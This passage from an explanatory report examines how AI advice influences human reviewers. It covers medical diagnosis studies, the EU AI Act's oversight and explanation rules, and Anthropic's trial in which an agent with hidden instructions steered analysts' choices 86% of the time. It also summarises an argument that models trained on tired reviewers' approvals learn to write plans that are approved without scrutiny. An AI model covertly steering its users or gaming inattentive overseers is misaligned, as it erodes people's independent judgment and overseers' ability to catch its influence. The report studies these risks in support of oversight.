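When clinicians answered first, they entered their assessment into the system, and this also influenced the AI. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The instructions told GPT-4 to analyse each case independently, but the clinician's entry seems to have anchored its answer. A second opinion that repeats the first is of little use for catching mistakes, and a doctor could easily take the agreement as confirmation. Designers can avoid this by having the software generate its answer before it receives the clinician's, and showing it only after the clinician has answered.

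The trial does not show what happens when the advice is wrong. GPT-4 alone scored at least as well as the clinicians who used it, so relying on it more was mostly a good idea. When clinicians answered before consulting the AI, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted it and fell in 12.

### What expertise changes

In Zewe's article, Xu attributes the difference between the groups to how they use an explanation. A clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's reasoning against their training, while a layperson uses that reasoning to form an opinion. This fits the biography experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which highlighted words helped people reject wrong advice only when the question was easy.

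But having a diagnosis in mind is not enough to resist wrong advice, since the students in Khanna and colleagues' study often had the right answer and abandoned it. People also need to recognise what is wrong with the advice, or have good reason to trust their own judgment more than the AI's. Both may come with practice, because experienced doctors have seen harmless moles that look like melanomas and know how often their first impressions are wrong.

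Even so, AI errors can mislead experienced physicians. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI before they worked through six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Those whose version contained planted errors scored significantly lower than those whose version did not. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment followed most of the wrong diagnoses that GPT-4 put at the top of a list of five.

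Some of the differences between beginners and experts in these studies may reflect how hard the questions were, as with the physicians' low unaided scores. A fairer comparison would include only cases that each person had answered correctly alone, and measure how often wrong advice changed their answer. Khanna and colleagues came close to this by dividing their results by first choice, but their participants were all students.

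### Differences from clinical practice

The physicians in Xu and colleagues' study had to diagnose a skin condition from one photograph. In a clinic, they could examine the patient and ask how long the rash had been there and whether a tick had bitten the patient. This information would probably improve the physicians' own judgment and could also help them notice when an AI is wrong.

The mix of cases was also unrealistic, because half of the moles that laypeople saw were melanomas, and in ordinary life far more are harmless. Suppose people photograph 1,000 moles, of which 20 are melanomas, and a classifier correctly labels 85% of the melanomas and 85% of the harmless moles. It will find 17 melanomas, miss 3, and wrongly flag 147 harmless moles. About 90% of its melanoma warnings will be wrong, while its "harmless" labels will almost always be right. An explanation that makes every label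 more convincing would then mostly send healthy people to the doctor, and occasionally lead someone to ignore a cancer. The accuracy figures from the experiment don't show whether that would be better or worse than giving no explanation.

Naming the disease is only part of the decision. A physician who can't tell whether a mole is dangerous can refer the patient to a dermatologist or arrange a biopsy, and a layperson mainly needs to know whether to see a doctor. In a trial described in *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026), people who used an AI tool identified skin conditions correctly 22.8% of the time, compared with 7.9% for people who searched the web. The tool also made them more confident but did not improve their understanding of what to do next.

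## Human oversight in EU law and in work with AI agents

The European Union's AI Act relies on human reviewers as a safeguard for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants or assessing whether someone can repay a loan. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it, such as a bank that buys credit-scoring software.

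### What the AI Act requires

Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which foreseeable circumstances could affect its accuracy. They must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output only "where applicable", so not every system has to explain its answers. Accuracy figures can help a reviewer decide how far to rely on a system in general, but they don't show which of its answers are wrong.

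Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
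- stop the system safely

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications. Awareness alone may not help much, since neither Sherbino and colleagues' bias training nor the briefing on manipulation in *AI Watchdog* had a clear benefit. The power to override an answer is also limited, because a reviewer must first recognise that the answer is wrong. In the newest account of the MIT Solve experiment, written rationales made productive overrides less common.

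Some causes of overreliance are outside the provider's control. A bank decides how many loan applications a clerk must process in a day, and a clerk with two minutes for each may accept whatever the software recommends. Article 14 allows for oversight measures carried out by the deployer, and Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article specifies what share of errors an overseer should catch. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), it remains difficult to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer recognises automation bias.

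For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a database, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The benefit of a second check depends on how independent it is from the first. If each person misses 40% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, 16% will get past both. If both accept the same explanation, the figure could be close to 40%.

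Articles 13 and 14 do not apply to high-risk systems yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

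The start date of Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, is less clear. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, another law firm's summary, gives new dates for sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. An unofficial pre-amendment edition of Article 86 gives 2 August 2026. If that date still stands, the right already applies. But it covers decisions based on high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Lawyers could therefore dispute whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

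### Explanations for people affected by a decision

Article 86 lets people ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the uses in Annex III, but only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a research programme, its practical effect may be limited, partly because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, contains an equivalent right.

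Such an explanation is mainly meant to let people contest a decision. BEUC (2026), a European consumer organisation, argues that Article 86 must enable consumers to challenge AI decisions effectively. According to a manual on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action.

An explanation can help someone contest a decision without making the reviewer more accurate. Suppose a lender's software counts two missed payments against an applicant, and one of them is a clerical error. The clerk reviews the same faulty record that the software used, so the explanation gives them no reason for doubt. The applicant knows that the disputed payment arrived on time and can prove it.

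Auditors use explanations differently, to look for patterns across thousands of decisions, such as heavy reliance on postcodes, that may not look suspicious in any single case.

People may be able to check a single answer without a faithful explanation, but they need one to contest a decision or audit a system. An applicant given a plausible but invented reason will dispute the wrong point, and an auditor who reads thousands of invented reasons will learn little about the system. An argument that a language model produces after the fact could therefore satisfy its readers and still be useless for either purpose.

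The experiments on reviewers' accuracy are therefore not an argument against Article 86. Giving applicants good explanations also does not show that a deployer's own reviewers catch errors.

To explain the AI's role in a decision, the deployer also has to know what that role was. If a reviewer made the final decision, the deployer may have to rely on the reviewer's account, and people's accounts of working with AI can leave out how much it influenced them.

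### Anthropic's trial with data analysts

Anthropic makes Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. Its *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. In October 2026, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reported a trial of this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, which uses statistics to estimate what an intervention changed.

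The analysts used Claude Code to study an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative, which wanted to know whether to extend the service to all its farms or end it. The cooperative's board required a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) describes the five decisions the analysts had to make, each with two defensible options.

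| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time | Compare levels, with statistical adjustments |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms | All members |
| How to weight farms | Equally | By production |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | End it |

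The first four decisions could determine the fifth. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), each of them could change the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to put it above or below the board's threshold.

For each decision by each analyst, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) explains that the agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts did not know about the coin flip.

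The analysts chose the agent's option on 86% of the four analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. The table gives the effects the researchers had planned to estimate. Its first row shows the same result as a difference of 72 percentage points, since analysts on average chose an option 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% when the agent favoured the alternative.

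| Effect of the agent's preference | Estimate | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| On the four analytical choices | +72 points | < 0.001 |
| On the final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| On recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| On switching after taking a side | +53 points | < 0.001 |

The last row covers analysts who already had an opinion. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed, which implies that they switched in about 7% when it agreed.

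The agent had no significant direct effect on the final recommendation, but it had an indirect one. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the first four decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always predicting the more common recommendation.

When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Professionals normally justify a statistical method by giving reasons for it, not by naming whoever suggested it, so the analysts hadn't necessarily forgotten or hidden the agent's part. Still, someone who read only these justifications would seldom learn that an agent was involved.

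The analysts were not beginners, though KIberblick reports that nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience. They were new to farming data. According to IT之家, neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence. The trial used one task with synthetic data and an agent instructed to take a side. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 analysts had started.

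An ordinary agent also favors some options over others. KIberblick reports that when the researchers gave the agent no side to argue, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

The agent may also have improved the work. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, with median times of 90 and 65 minutes. But according to 新智元, the group without AI was 11 people who had chosen not to use it. The 55% therefore represents about six people, and the group may have differed from the AI users in skill or care.

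### Influence where both options are defensible

The agent's advice on the analytical decisions was defensible whichever way the coin landed, so following it could not count as overreliance. Herdağdelen and colleagues note that the usual definitions of overreliance assume a known right answer. The coin flip instead measures the agent's influence, because it had nothing to do with the farms or the data and could affect the analysts' choices only through the agent.

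Strong influence is sometimes harmless. An analyst who considers two methods equally good loses nothing by taking the agent's suggestion. But several such choices can add up to a recommendation that would have been different if the analyst had picked the alternatives. The board would probably want to know that, and a reviewer who looks only for mistakes would miss it because none of the choices was a mistake.

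The number of people using the same agent also matters. If ten teams analyse the same data with a model that nearly always picks the same five options, they will tend to reach the same conclusion, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of such false consensus. The abstract of *Who's Aligned to Whom?* applies the concern to AI safety research, where scientists may use models to help them study models.

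The trial can't show how much of the influence came from the agent's arguments. The agent also stated a preference, and KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions the agent did so before the analyst had taken a position. Anchoring alone could have had a large effect. In the MIT Solve experiment, GPT-4's recommendations raised agreement considerably even without a rationale. To isolate the effect of explanation, the researchers would have needed a group whose agent named the option it favoured without arguing for it. They leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply deferred to the agent.

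Delegating an analysis to an AI agent carries the more familiar risk that the analysis will be wrong. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe 20 professionals who used an agent to complete a data-science hiring test while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, so they finished less of the test. An employer who counted only completed tasks would have underrated these experts.

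### Proposals for supporting overseers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires. It builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", which observed that operators of a capable automated system lose the skills and awareness they need when it fails. Users of an agent also have to approve one action after another, and people who do this for long stop paying close attention to what they approve.

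Mitchell and colleagues describe how training could make this worse. A tired reviewer might approve a plan because it reads smoothly. If developers count that approval as a success and train the next model on it, the model learns to write plans that people approve without much thought.

This is a position paper with no experiment. Its evidence that people's abilities decline includes users' self-reports and early studies, such as one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Experiments on explanations usually last one session, so they can't test for a decline over months. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, such experiments overestimate how well reviewers will perform after a year in the job.

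The paper collects proposals for developers and employers under six headings. The right-hand column of the table gives the closest evidence from experiments on AI advice.

| Heading | Examples | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording one's own view first; answering questions about the assumptions behind an approval | Forcing reduced overreliance in the meal experiment, but required replies and questions about a plan's assumptions had no clear benefit |
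| Decision design | Asking for approval only where it needs human judgment; reviewing related actions together; automatic checks | A warning about odd apartments improved price estimates |
| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking review times and overrides; planting known errors | Researchers use planted errors to measure overreliance, not to reduce it |
| Training and exercises | Practising without AI; learning what errors to expect | Planted errors misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI |
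| Workload | Breaks, rotation and shifts | No direct test |
| Role design | Reviewers who have the right expertise and gain nothing from approving | Larger bonuses for right answers reduced overreliance on hard mazes |

Strategic friction has been tested most directly, because it includes cognitive forcing, but the results are mixed. Most of the other evidence is indirect. For example, a bonus for solving a maze is different from a job in which careful reviewing counts towards promotion. Mitchell and colleagues present two of the monitoring methods as new. One tracks whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and the other tracks whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires.

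According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies with largely artificial checking tasks, and researchers are only beginning to study oversight in real settings. Even the proposals with experimental support may therefore work differently for someone who supervises an agent all day.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider better explanations, reasoning traces and logs necessary but not sufficient to solve the problem, because people rarely examine every detail and explanations can be wrong or act as anchors. Explanations also can't relieve a reviewer's fatigue or change an employer's productivity targets.

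### Requiring proof that reviewers catch errors

An employer could test its reviewers by planting known errors among the AI's real answers and counting how many they catch. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors canaries and suggest that a reviewer who misses them should get a break, different work or more training.

The share of errors caught isn't enough on its own, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch them all. Let *e* be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, *d* the share of those that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of right answers that the reviewer wrongly changes. The error rate after review is

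*e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f*

and reviewing helps only if *e·d* is greater than *(1 − e)·f*. Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time and a reviewer corrects 60% of its errors. If the reviewer spoils 2% of the right answers, the final error rate is 3.9%, an improvement on 5%. If they spoil 4%, it is 5.8%, and the employer would make fewer mistakes without the review. The same measurements, with and without explanations, would show whether an explanation helps the people who actually use it.

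Planted errors must resemble the AI's real mistakes, or reviewers will learn to spot the fakes, and the employer must remove any that reviewers miss before they affect anyone. Small numbers of planted errors also give imprecise results. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the 95% margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way, and even with 100 errors it is about 10, so an employer could judge a whole department this way more easily than one person. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could use for other purposes, and that people may start working towards the measure instead of the goal behind it.

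Regulators could ask for similar evidence. Article 13 already requires providers to state a system's accuracy. A rule could require them to test the system with people like its intended overseers, and to publish how many of its errors those people caught and how many of its right answers they rejected. The tests would need realistic working conditions, because a reviewer with ten minutes per case may catch errors that one with two minutes would miss. They should also cover different kinds of users, since explanations of wrong advice led some medical students to abandon right answers.

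Planted errors don't help with decisions like those in the Anthropic trial, where neither option is wrong. KIberblick reports that the researchers suggest agents should give the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view first. The trial didn't test either suggestion.

For such an analysis, an employer could require the agent to report results under every reasonable combination of choices. Four decisions with two options each give 16 combinations, which an agent can run quickly. If the farm service meets the board's threshold in 15 of them, the agent's choices hardly matter. If it does so in eight, the recommendation depends on judgment calls, and the board can discuss which measure of productivity it cares about.
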